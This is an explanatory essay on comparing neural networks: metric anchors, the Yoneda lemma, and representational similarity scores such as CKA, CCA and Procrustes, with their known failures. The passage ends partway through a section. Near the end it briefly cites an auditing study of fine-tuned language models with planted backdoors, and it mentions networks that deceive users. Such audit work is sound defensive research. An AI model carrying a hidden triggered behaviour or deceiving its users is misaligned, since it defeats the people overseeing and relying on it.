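# Can a neural network be characterized purely by its relations to other networks?

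## What would it mean to describe a network only by its relations to others?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a sentence. The function works in stages called layers, each made up of units. A unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces negative totals with zero. Under this rule, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 produces 5. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −1 and it produces 0. The number a unit produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of the last layer are the network's output. For a language model (a network that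 continues text), they amount to a probability for every possible next fragment of text.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, describes a network as a chain of functions, one per layer, each applied to the previous one's output. If we run a few hundred inputs through the chain up to some layer, that layer's representation of them is a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit.

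One can describe a neural network by printing its weights, its representations, or its outputs on some list of inputs. These descriptions are intrinsic, meaning that they come from the network itself and mention no other network. Much of what they contain is accidental. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with their weights, changes the printed weights but none of the outputs.

A relational description of a network consists only of comparisons with other networks. For example, it might list a distance of 0.3 from network P, a distance of 1.2 from network Q, and so on, without including any weights or activations. The networks on the list are the reference set, and the inputs used to compare them are the probe set. The question in the title is whether such a description could ever capture everything about the network.

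Researchers mostly compare networks in four ways. They score how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs in their representations, such as whether both put cats near dogs and far from lorries. They test whether the early layers of one network can feed the late layers of another through a small trained map, which is called stitching. They measure the behavioural distance between two networks, which is how far apart their outputs are on a probe set. They also look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for something recognizable, and check which ones both networks have.

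These comparisons all start from measurements that are not relational, since somebody has to run both networks and record their outputs. For example, *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) computes each language model's coordinates from the probabilities that the model itself gives to a set of texts. The squared distance between two models' coordinates is then approximately proportional to the KL divergence between them (a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when the two are equal). The description becomes relational when someone keeps the distances and discards the coordinates, and its value depends on how much information this loses.

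### Why a list of distances might be enough

A short mathematical argument suggests that describing a network only by its relations to others loses very little. Suppose that networks are points in a metric space, which is a set with a distance d(x, y) between any two of its points. The distance is never negative, is the same in both directions, obeys the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route), and is zero exactly when the two points are the same. Then the list of distances from x to every point in the space, including x itself, identifies x. The list has a zero at the entry for x, so if a point y has the same list, d(y, x) is also zero, which means that y is x.

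The lists also preserve the geometry, because the largest difference between corresponding entries in the lists for x and y equals the distance d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no two corresponding entries can differ by more than d(x, y). The entries that record the distance to y differ by exactly that much, since the entry is d(x, y) in x's list and zero in y's. *Alexandrov geometry* (2019) presents this as the Kuratowski embedding, which maps the space into a space of distance functions while preserving all its distances.

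This theorem is valid but somewhat trivial, because its proof relies entirely on the entry that compares a point with itself. Someone who wants to characterize an unfamiliar network does not already have that network, labeled, in the reference set. They have only some number of other networks, and the proof does not show what distances to other points can determine.

### Three anchors in the plane

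The plane is a good place to find out. Take A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 3). These are anchors: reference points whose identity (here, whose position) somebody already knows. (Some methods use anchor inputs inside a single network, which is a separate matter.) An unknown point (x, y) lies at distance √5 from A and √13 from B. In coordinates:

x² + y² = 5 and (x − 4)² + y² = 13.

Subtracting the left equation from the right one gives 16 − 8x = 8, so x = 1 and y² = 4. Two points satisfy both equations, (1, 2) and (1, −2). The distance to C distinguishes them, because it is √2 from (1, 2) and √26 from (1, −2). If the measured distance is √2, the point is (1, 2).

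Adding more anchors on the line through A and B would not help, because every point (t, 0) on that line is at the same distance, √((1 − t)² + 4), from both candidates, (1, 2) and (1, −2). *On the k-metric Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2016) states the general rule in terms of bisectors, where the bisector of two points is the set of all points equally far from both. A reference set distinguishes all points of the space if and only if no bisector contains the whole set. The line AB is the bisector of the two candidates, so anchors on it cannot separate them.

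Fifty reference networks with the same design, training data and training recipe may have the same problem as the thousand anchors on one line. Each could be equally far from two networks that differ from each other in a way that the fifty do not.

In Euclidean space of d dimensions, d + 1 anchors are enough to identify a point (three in the plane), provided they do not all lie in a common line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. But *Is it possible to determine a point lying in a simplex* (2015) notes that d + 1 anchors in general position are usually not enough when length is measured in some other way. For example, taxicab distance adds the horizontal and vertical gaps between two points. By that measure, (5, 4) and (4, 5) are both at distance 9 from A, 5 from B and 6 from C, so the three anchors that were enough with straight-line distance do not distinguish these two points. With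 networks, nobody knows in advance how many dimensions there are, and the score is rarely straight-line distance, so the Euclidean count of anchors does not carry over.

The number of anchors needed can also be smaller than expected. *On the k-metric Dimension of Metric Spaces* gives the example of a space whose only points are the square roots of the prime numbers, on a line. No point there is equally far from two others, so the distance to any single anchor identifies every point. The space is contrived, but a network is likewise far easier to identify from a short list of known candidates than from among all possible networks.

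Distances to reference points can also tell two points apart without determining how far apart they are. The points (1, 2) and (1, −2) are 4 units from each other, but the largest gap in their distances to A, B and C is √26 − √2, or about 3.68, which gives only a lower limit. Both points are √5 from A, so the route through A gives an upper limit of 2√5, or about 4.47. Someone who had only the two lists of distances, and did not know that the points lay in a plane, could conclude that the distance was between 3.68 and 4.47, but not that it was 4. *On Metrizability, Completeness and Compactness in Modular Pseudometric Topologies* (2025) calls a reference set "adequate" if the largest gap equals the distance for every pair of points. A, B and C are not adequate in this sense, although they identify every point of the plane.

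### When the relation is blind, or blurred

Adding more reference networks doesn't help if the relation fails to separate different networks. Suppose the distance between two networks is the difference between their scores on a test. Two networks that each score 90% are then at distance zero, though they may get different questions wrong. By the triangle inequality, every other network is equally far from both, so no set of reference networks can distinguish them.

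A score is invariant to a change in a network or representation if the change leaves the score the same. For representations, Klabunde and colleagues call a score m invariant to a group of transformations if applying any transformations from the group to R and R′, not necessarily the same one to each, leaves m(R, R′) unchanged. The groups they list range from reorderings of the units, through rotations and rescalings of the whole representation, to arbitrary invertible linear maps with a shift added.

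Researchers often want a score that compares networks to be invariant to some changes, such as reordering the units in a layer, since that order is arbitrary. In a true metric, distance zero means "the same", but for representations researchers typically relax this to "equivalent under the transformations that the score ignores". A network's distances to other networks can then identify at most a class of equivalent networks. This is a problem if one member of the class has an ability or a tendency that another lacks, but not if the members differ only in details like unit order.

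Measurements must also be exact enough for the reference set in use. Suppose the third anchor is at (2, 0.1), a tenth of a unit off the line AB. The two candidates are about 2.15 and 2.33 units from it, so exact measurements would separate them, but an error of a tenth of a unit can leave both possible. Comparisons of networks always carry some error because they use finitely many inputs. Even without error, a finite table of rounded scores can distinguish only so much. Language models add another source of error, since the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) therefore treats each answer as a random draw. It turns answers into vectors, defines the true dissimilarity of two models from their average answers to a set of queries, and distinguishes this from the dissimilarity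 computed from a sample.

### A map without names

The anchors A, B and C had coordinates. Without those, we have only a table of distances between points. Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, show that rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole set of points doesn't change the table, so we can't recover the set's absolute position or orientation from it.

Their illustration uses the Swiss railway timetable. They took the travel times between Lausanne, Geneva, Zürich, Neuchâtel and Bern (33 minutes from Lausanne to Geneva, 158 from Geneva to Zürich) and applied classical multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of distances into positions. After they rotated and scaled the positions to fit an actual map, they had a surprisingly good map of the five cities. They needed the actual map because travel times alone don't determine compass directions,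 so Geneva could just as well have been in the east.

*Concentration bounds* and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) use the same method to map language models. The second paper's measure of affinity also works for models that have answered entirely different questions. If the table contains true Euclidean distances, the method recovers the models' positions up to a rigid motion, as it did for the cities. A direction such as "left" or "up" on the map has no meaning until someone finds out what the models in that direction have in common.

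The Swiss table also had the names of the cities on its rows, and without them we could learn even less from it. Someone with a map of A, B and C could still match three unnamed points to the right corners, because the triangle's sides, 3, 4 and 5, all differ in length. This would not work if the triangle were equilateral. Without a map, we would know only the triangle's shape. Similarly, from a table of distances among unnamed networks we may learn that network 7 is close to network 12 and far from network 3. But we cannot tell from this whether network 7 can translate Finnish or deceives its users until somebody has examined network 12 or network 3 by other means.

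That examination is an intrinsic description, which makes it harder to call the characterization purely relational. The approach may still reduce the number of networks that need close study. Dokmanić and colleagues remark that anchors are typically few compared with the points to be placed, and one might likewise study a handful of networks closely and locate the rest by their distances. But this assumes that networks close on the chosen score are also close in the property of interest, which experiments have to establish because geometry does not guarantee it.

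### The Yoneda lemma

The idea that a thing is determined by its relations has a much more general form in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. A category consists of objects and maps. A map from A to B and a map from B to C compose into a map from A to C. Every object also has an identity map to itself, and composing another map with it leaves that map unchanged. Sets and functions form a category, as do vector spaces and linear maps. Two objects are isomorphic if some map from one to the other has an inverse, and category theorists treat isomorphic objects as the same for nearly all purposes.

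By the Yoneda lemma, the structure-preserving maps between an object and every object in its category together determine that object up to isomorphism. Smithe (2023), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, compares this to the linguist J. R. Firth's remark that you know a word by the company it keeps.

The proof works like the metric argument, with the identity map playing the role that the zero in the list of distances played there. Suppose that, for every object X, the maps from X to A match up one to one with the maps from X to B, in a way that respects composition. When X is A, this matching pairs the identity map of A with some map f from A to B. When X is B, it pairs some map g from B to A with the identity map of B. Because the matching respects composition, f and g are inverses, so A and B are isomorphic.

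*Metric-like spaces as enriched categories* (Willerton, 2025) traces this resemblance to a 1967 seminar, during which the mathematician William Lawvere noticed that the triangle inequality has the same form as the rule for composing maps. If the distance from x to y takes the place of the set of maps from x to y, a metric space becomes a generalized kind of category. Yoneda's construction then sends each point to its list of distances and preserves the distances between points. This generalization also allows distances that differ by direction and distances of zero between different points, both of which occur among the scores that people use on networks.

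The Yoneda lemma uses all the maps to an object, from every object, together with how they compose. A researcher has only a few numerical scores, so the lemma does not guarantee that enough comparisons will characterize a network. nLab's *Yoneda lemma*, an entry in an online reference work on category theory, gives an example of a category with two objects, A and B, and exactly two maps from each object to itself and two to the other. Every count is 2, so counting maps cannot distinguish A from B. The difference lies entirely in how the maps compose. No map from one object to the other, followed by a map back, equals the identity, so A and B are not isomorphic.

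Numbers are sometimes enough. The same entry cites László Lovász's 1967 theorem that two finite relational structures (finite graphs, for example) are isomorphic exactly when every finite structure has the same number of maps into each. But this condition requires exact counts for infinitely many structures.

Neural networks do not come with a category attached, so someone has to decide what counts as a structure-preserving map between two of them. If they decide that there is exactly one map from any network to any other, then all networks are isomorphic, and the lemma still holds but does not help tell them apart.

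Published work that brings the lemma into machine learning often applies it to objects other than networks. Yuan (2022), in *On the Power of Foundation Models*, builds a category from a single trained network. Its objects are the network's inputs, and two inputs count as the same object if the network represents them identically. Yuan uses the lemma to show that prompting can solve a task exactly when some prompt has the same relations to the inputs as the task does. This result concerns what one network can do with its data and involves no comparison with a second network. *Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more broadly proposes studying any element of a machine-learning system through the relations around it, much as algebraists study a ring through its modules.

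*Topos Theory for Generative AI and LLMs* (Mahadevan, 2025) describes a category from Bradley and colleagues whose objects are sentence fragments. The map from one fragment to another is the probability that the first continues as the second, such as "I am flying" continuing as "I am flying to Singapore". In Mahadevan's own category, by contrast, the objects are the functions computed by Transformers, the design behind most language models. A map from f to f′ is a pair of translations, one for inputs and one for outputs, such that translating the input and then applying f′ gives the same result as applying f and then translating the output. The category is meant for designing new architectures by combining networks, and it uses no measured scores.

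Even in this category, describing a network only up to isomorphism loses a lot of information. Two functions are isomorphic if both translations are invertible. A network that answers every yes-or-no question correctly is therefore isomorphic to one that always gives the opposite answer, because swapping "yes" and "no" in the output is an invertible translation. No profile of maps in the category can distinguish the two.

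## What do representational similarity scores compare, and what do they discard?

To compare two representations, researchers run two networks on the same probe set and record the activations of one layer from each. This gives two tables, X and Y. Their rows correspond because the inputs are the same, but their columns don't. For example, unit 12 in one network has no particular relation to unit 12 in the other, and the layers may have different numbers of units. So we can't compare the tables by subtracting one from the other. Representational similarity scores get around this by ignoring some changes to a table, and they differ mainly in which changes they ignore.

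A very small example is enough to show the differences. Take a layer of two units that produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) for three inputs, and call this table X. Each column adds up to zero, so X is already centred. (Most scores start by subtracting each column's average, so that shifting a whole representation makes no difference.) Now make two altered copies:

- Rotating the three points by 45 degrees gives the rows (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, −1.41).
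- Stretching the first axis tenfold gives the rows (10, 0), (0, 1) and (−10, −1).

The next layer could undo either change by adjusting its weights. Whether the copies count as "the same" as X depends on the score.

### Comparing inputs with inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare how brain regions respond to the same stimuli (*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, 2025). For each network, one makes a table of the dissimilarities between its responses to every pair of inputs. The table has one row and one column per input, so it has no entries for individual units. One then correlates the two networks' tables, traditionally with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the entries.

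In X, the distances between inputs 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are √2, √5 and √5. The rotated copy has the same distances, so its RSA score with X is 1. In the stretched copy, the distances are √101, √401 and √104. Inputs 1 and 3 are now the furthest apart, where before they tied with inputs 2 and 3, so the rank correlation drops to 0.87. RSA with these distances ignores rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and any other distortion that keeps the distances in the same order.

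Linear CKA uses dot products where RSA uses distances. (The dot product of two rows is what you get by multiplying their matching entries and adding up.) Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks, with the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the sum we get by multiplying the two networks' dot-product tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry. For X, the dot-product table has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). For the stretched copy, it has the rows (100, 0, −100), (0, 1, −1) and (−100, −1, 101). Multiplying matching entries gives

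100 + 0 + 100 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 100 + 1 + 202 = 505.

The squared entries of the first table add up to 10 and those of the second to 40,204, so CKA is 505 / √(10 × 40,204), or about 0.80. Rotation doesn't change the dot products, so CKA for the rotated copy is 10 / √(10 × 10) = 1. Like RSA, CKA stays the same under rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, but it changes when one axis is stretched relative to the others.

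### Comparing mixtures of units

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units whose values over the probe set correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues in this way until it has p pairs, where p is the number of units in the narrower layer. The score is either the average of the pairs' correlations ρᵢ, Σρᵢ/p, or the average of their squares, Σρᵢ²/p.

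Any weighted sum of X's units can also be formed from the stretched units by giving the first unit a tenth of its original weight. Both correlations are therefore 1, and so is the score. The same reasoning applies to every invertible linear map, meaning any mixing and stretching of the units that another linear map can reverse.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) presents this invariance as CCA's main advantage, because CCA can find shared structure in representations that look different on the surface. Kornblith and colleagues objected that a score with this invariance fails for wide layers. They proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, and its representation has full rank (no input's row is a weighted sum of the others), the score is the same whatever the representation is. Our example has this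 problem even with two units and three inputs, because centring leaves only two independent directions and the two units span both. If we replaced X with the unrelated rows (5, 1), (−2, 7) and (−3, −8), CCA would still be 1.

They also objected that the relative size of the axes is meaningful. Gradient descent tends to learn first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA is in effect CCA with each pair of directions, one from each network, weighted by the product of their variances. Two earlier variants of CCA also reduce the influence of low-variance directions. SVCCA drops them before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the layer's activity.

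"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. A layer in one network should be most similar to the layer in the same position in another. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1%, and the average canonical correlation 1.4%. The gap was much smaller for Transformers, on which every score did reasonably well.

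### Laying one shape over the other

A Procrustes distance is what remains after we turn one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

If we scale both tables to the same overall size, we can report the mismatch as an angle whose cosine is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. For X and its stretched copy, the cosine is √565 / (2 × √202), or about 0.84, so the angle is about 33 degrees. For X and its rotated copy, the angle is zero.

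*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method for measuring the distance between two networks' representations. The method uses a chosen set of transformations that preserve lengths, such as all rotations or only the reorderings of units, and takes the smallest distance that remains after applying them. This distance is a true metric as long as the transformations can be reversed and combined without leaving the set.

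RSA, CCA and CKA scores are symmetric, but subtracting them from 1 does not always give a metric, because the resulting distances can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one network's layer encodes only whether a picture is bright, a second network's encodes only whether it is large, and a third network's encodes both equally strongly. If brightness and size are uncorrelated on the probe set, the first two layers have a CKA of 0, so the distance between them is 1. Each has a CKA of 1/√2 with the third, which gives a distance of about 0.29. The two distances to the third layer add up to about 0.59, which is less than the distance of 1 between the first two.

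The fix is to use the angle whose cosine is the score. The two networks are then 90 degrees apart, and each is 45 degrees from the third. Lange, Kwok and colleagues explain in *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) that this angle is the length of an arc on a sphere whose points are the centred dot-product tables, scaled to unit size. Williams and colleagues applied the same fix to the average canonical correlation.

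| Score | Changes it ignores | X and its rotated copy | X and its stretched copy | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, anything that keeps distances in order | 1 | 0.87 | No |
| Average CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | Only as an angle |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.80 | Only as an angle |
| Procrustes angle | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0° | 33° | Yes |
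| Permutation distance | Reordering of units | 1.53 | 12.7 | Yes |

A score can be a metric and still be useless as a measure of distance. Lange and colleagues give the example of a score that is 0 for equivalent representations and 1 for all others. The shape metrics are more informative. Williams and colleagues found that they could place networks in an ordinary Euclidean space with little distortion of the shape distances, so the geometry of anchors in the plane may carry over to networks better than one would expect.

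All of this concerns one probe set. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that a CKA score certifies only the sampled representations unless the inputs are rich enough to determine the rest. The sample may need to be large, too. In one of Williams and colleagues' comparisons of convolutional layers, a rotation-invariant distance was still rising when they had used all 10,000 test images. (Scores also tend to rise with the width and depth of the networks, whatever those have learned.)

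### What a high score establishes

A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of a layer's units to read out something, such as whether a photograph contains a cat. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several similarity scores equal the average agreement between the best linear decoders for two networks.

They start with a target z, which assigns one number to each of M inputs. For each network they choose the decoder weights w that maximize

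(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The decoder's objective has two terms. The first rewards outputs that line up with the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on a matrix G(X). The agreement between two networks is the dot product of their decoders' outputs, averaged over random targets and then normalized. This score is exactly linear CKA if the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, and CCA with squared correlations if it applies only to the size of the decoder's output.

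We can check the CKA case on X and its stretched copy. Suppose the task is to single out one randomly chosen input, so the target is 1 for that input and 0 for the others. The best decoder's output is then, up to a constant, that input's column in the dot-product table. The agreements for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 200, 2 and 303, which add up to 505, the numerator we found before. The two networks' outputs for input 2 point in exactly the same direction, but they add only 2 to the total because input 2 has no component along the stretched axis.

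So a high CKA does establish a functional similarity, in that simple decoders would extract much the same signals from both layers. However, the theorem assumes that the target's values on different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so knowing the answer for one photograph of a cat would not help us predict the answer for another. Most tasks people care about don't meet this assumption. The result is also an average over tasks, so the networks could still disagree badly on an important one. Harvey and colleagues give a formula for the worst case, which researchers could report alongside the score. A decoder may also extract information that the network itself never uses.

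A small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' decoders are close on average. The converse holds only if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

### Testing the scores against known differences

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested whether the scores track differences that matter in practice. They deleted principal components (directions of variation, ranked by variance) from the last layer of BERT, a family of language models, starting with the smallest. To see how much usable information was left, they trained a linear classifier on the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews. They called a change detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two BERTs that differed only in their random seed.

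By that standard, CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the damage at about 85% deleted (accuracy 70%) and PWCCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%).

PWCCA had the opposite fault of being too sensitive to noise. It put the seventh layers of two BERTs with different random seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of a single BERT.

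Ding and colleagues then made the test quantitative. They chose the best-performing network or layer as a reference, measured how far the others were from it on each score, and correlated these distances with the differences in performance. A selection of the rank correlations for language models:

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Film-review classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
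| Deleted components and pretraining seed | Film-review classifier | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym stress test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical stress test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most encouraging evidence that comparing representations can help predict capabilities. Distances between the models' representations of ordinary sentences partly predicted how the models would do on trick sentences. But those hundred models all started from a single pretrained BERT, and their accuracy on the trick sentences ranged from zero to nearly 60%. In the last two rows, where the models also differed in pretraining and accuracy varied less, the scores were of little or no use. The same was true for image networks on corrupted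 pictures, where no correlation exceeded 0.06.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and broader benchmark, found no score to recommend for general use. It ran 24 scores through six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets. Some tests checked whether a score tracked differences in the networks' predictions. Others checked whether it could group networks by how they were trained, for example by separating those that had learned from true labels from those that had memorized random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs.

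Small preprocessing choices made a large difference. Two of the scores are Procrustes distances that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to unit size. For one graph network, the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in the networks' predictions, while the unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret if its preprocessing isn't reported.

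### Moving CKA without changing the function

Ding and colleagues caught CKA staying high after real damage. It can also fall when nothing of consequence has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, take a representation, leave a fraction ρ of the points where they are (at most half), and move the rest a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

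ρ/(1 − ρ) × (squared length of the fixed points' average) / (average squared length of all points) × √D,

where D is the effective number of dimensions, a count of how many directions share the variance.

If we keep the first point of our X fixed and move the other two far away together, ρ is 1/3, the ratio of squared lengths is 3/4 and D is 1.6. The limit is ½ × ¾ × 1.26, or about 0.47. With 10,000 inputs, a fixed point of average length and a D of 100, the limit is about 0.001. Because CKA ignores shifts, moving every point but one is the same as moving that one point in the opposite direction. A single outlier can therefore lower the score from 1 to nearly 0, even though the other 9,999 inputs are arranged exactly as before.

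A network can easily contain such a shift without any change in its output, because the shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to it. Davari and colleagues also prove that pushing two classes of inputs apart can lower CKA even when the same flat boundary still separates them with the same margin. In experiments, they trained networks to have a higher or lower CKA while behaving almost as before. The experiments don't show that ordinary training produces such extreme cases, though they cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs explained the high CKA between the later layers of large networks. Anyone reporting a surprising score should at least check for outliers.

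### Loud features and quiet ones

A subtler problem arises in networks that nobody has tampered with. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about each input. One was easy, because a weighted sum of the inputs was enough to answer it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly, including on new inputs, but the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only around 5%.

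Scores that weight directions by variance will mostly reflect the answer to the easy question. If each answer occupied a single direction, and both networks had the same tenfold gap in variance, the easy answer would count a hundred times as much towards linear CKA, which weights directions by the product of their variances in the two networks. Lampinen and colleagues saw this effect with RSA. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look particularly similar even to each other.

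They traced the bias to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and what they learn first takes up more of the variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed this gap in variance. The second is that a hard feature can be computed in more ways. To compute whether exactly one of two switches is on, for example, a network can draw its internal boundaries in several ways, each of which discards different information. Two networks may therefore agree on every answer while their representations differ in ways that no linear map can remove.

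The bias makes it very hard to infer capabilities from these scores, because a rare or difficult skill, which may be the one we want to know about, could have almost no effect on the score. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in Transformers and convolutional networks, and for features that are rare in the training data.

### Does it matter which unit does what?

RSA, CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance are all unchanged by rotations, so none of them retains any information about individual units (neurons). In X, the first unit has the activations (1, 0, −1) on the three inputs and the second has (0, 1, −1). After the 45-degree rotation, they have (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, −1.41). The units now respond differently to the inputs, but all four scores still indicate a perfect match.

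One argument for treating rotated representations as equivalent is that a score has to ignore the order of the units anyway, and rotations include all reorderings. Kornblith and colleagues add that if the random starting weights favour no direction, rotating a layer's activations doesn't affect training on average. But rotations include far more than reorderings, and the effect of the rule inside each unit depends on the axes. Suppose two units have totals of 3 and −1, and the rule replaces negatives with zero. Applying it gives (3, 0). If we rotate the totals by 90 degrees first, we get (1, 3), which the rule leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that treating rotated representations as equivalent makes no sense when the axes already have meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright".

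Researchers disagree about whether a network's own axes have such meanings. For years, most interpretability researchers thought the axes did not. A well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few units uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If the assignment of concepts to units is arbitrary, a rotation-invariant score loses little by ignoring it.

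Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that the field misread this evidence. Much of the evidence came from an older image network in which almost no units in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata puts the share of units with one main job at about 90%, counting positive and negative activations separately. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that units are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

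*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic research blog, November 2026) examines both what activates each unit in a language model and what that unit adds to the model's output. One unit, for example, responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

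*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives evidence against a simple picture of large models, though not against individual units having meanings. It measured how many units 23 open models must keep active for each fragment of text to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. On balance, the units' axes now look much less arbitrary than they did when researchers designed similarity scores, so the scores probably discard more than their designers thought.

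Some scores do keep the axes. The permutation distance of Williams and colleagues allows only reorderings of the units, and it is 1.53 between X and its rotated copy. Other scores pair units by how strongly their activations correlate. A hard match pairs them one to one, and the best pairing for X and its rotated copy has an average correlation of 0.68. A soft match lets several units have the same partner. Both of X's units are then paired with the second rotated unit, and the average is 0.87. Soft matching penalizes a pair of networks less when one uses two units for what the other does with one, but the result can depend on which network's units are matched to the other's. Matching the rotated copy's units to X's gives 0.68 again.

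In ReSi, scores that keep the axes did not consistently track behaviour better. In the benchmark's BERT example, the correlation with differences in predictions was −0.01 for both hard and soft matching, against 0.48 for CKA. But the BERTs came from different pretraining seeds, and a poor match may only mean that the two networks distribute their computation differently across units. For an image network, soft matching had a higher correlation than CKA, 0.45 against 0.30.

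This difficulty disappears when one network is a modified copy of the other, because the units keep their positions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each unit of a fine-tuned language model with the same unit in the original. They used models with planted faults, including backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), and the comparison helped an auditor find what fine-tuning had added. A rotation-invariant score could at most have shown that the two models differed. For two networks trained from different random starting weights, researchers would first have to work out which units correspond.

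## Do capable networks come to agree on how inputs are related?

Researchers can use similarity scores to test whether separately trained networks arrange their inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that they do, and that the similarity grows as networks become larger and more capable. According to the hypothesis, networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" are two shadows of one scene.

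The evidence came from two experiments by Huh and colleagues. In the first, they counted how many of 19 classification tasks each of 78 vision models (networks that process images) could do well. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while those of the weak models varied much more. In the second, they compared vision models with language models. The two kinds of model take different inputs, so the researchers gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. This is surprising because the language models were trained only on text.

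### Counting shared neighbours

CKA had shown only a very weak trend, so Huh and colleagues mainly used a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input i, one finds its k nearest neighbours in the first network's representation, N(i), and in the second's, N′(i). The score is the average over all inputs of

(number of inputs in both N(i) and N′(i)) / k.

Suppose two networks place five pictures at these positions along a line:

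| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Second network | 1 | 0 | 3 | 34 | 30 |

In both networks, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the lorry and the bus. The horse is nearest to the dog in the first network and to the cat in the second. Four of the five nearest neighbours match, so the score for k = 1 is 0.8. The gap between animals and vehicles is 7 in one network and 27 in the other, but this difference does not affect the score.

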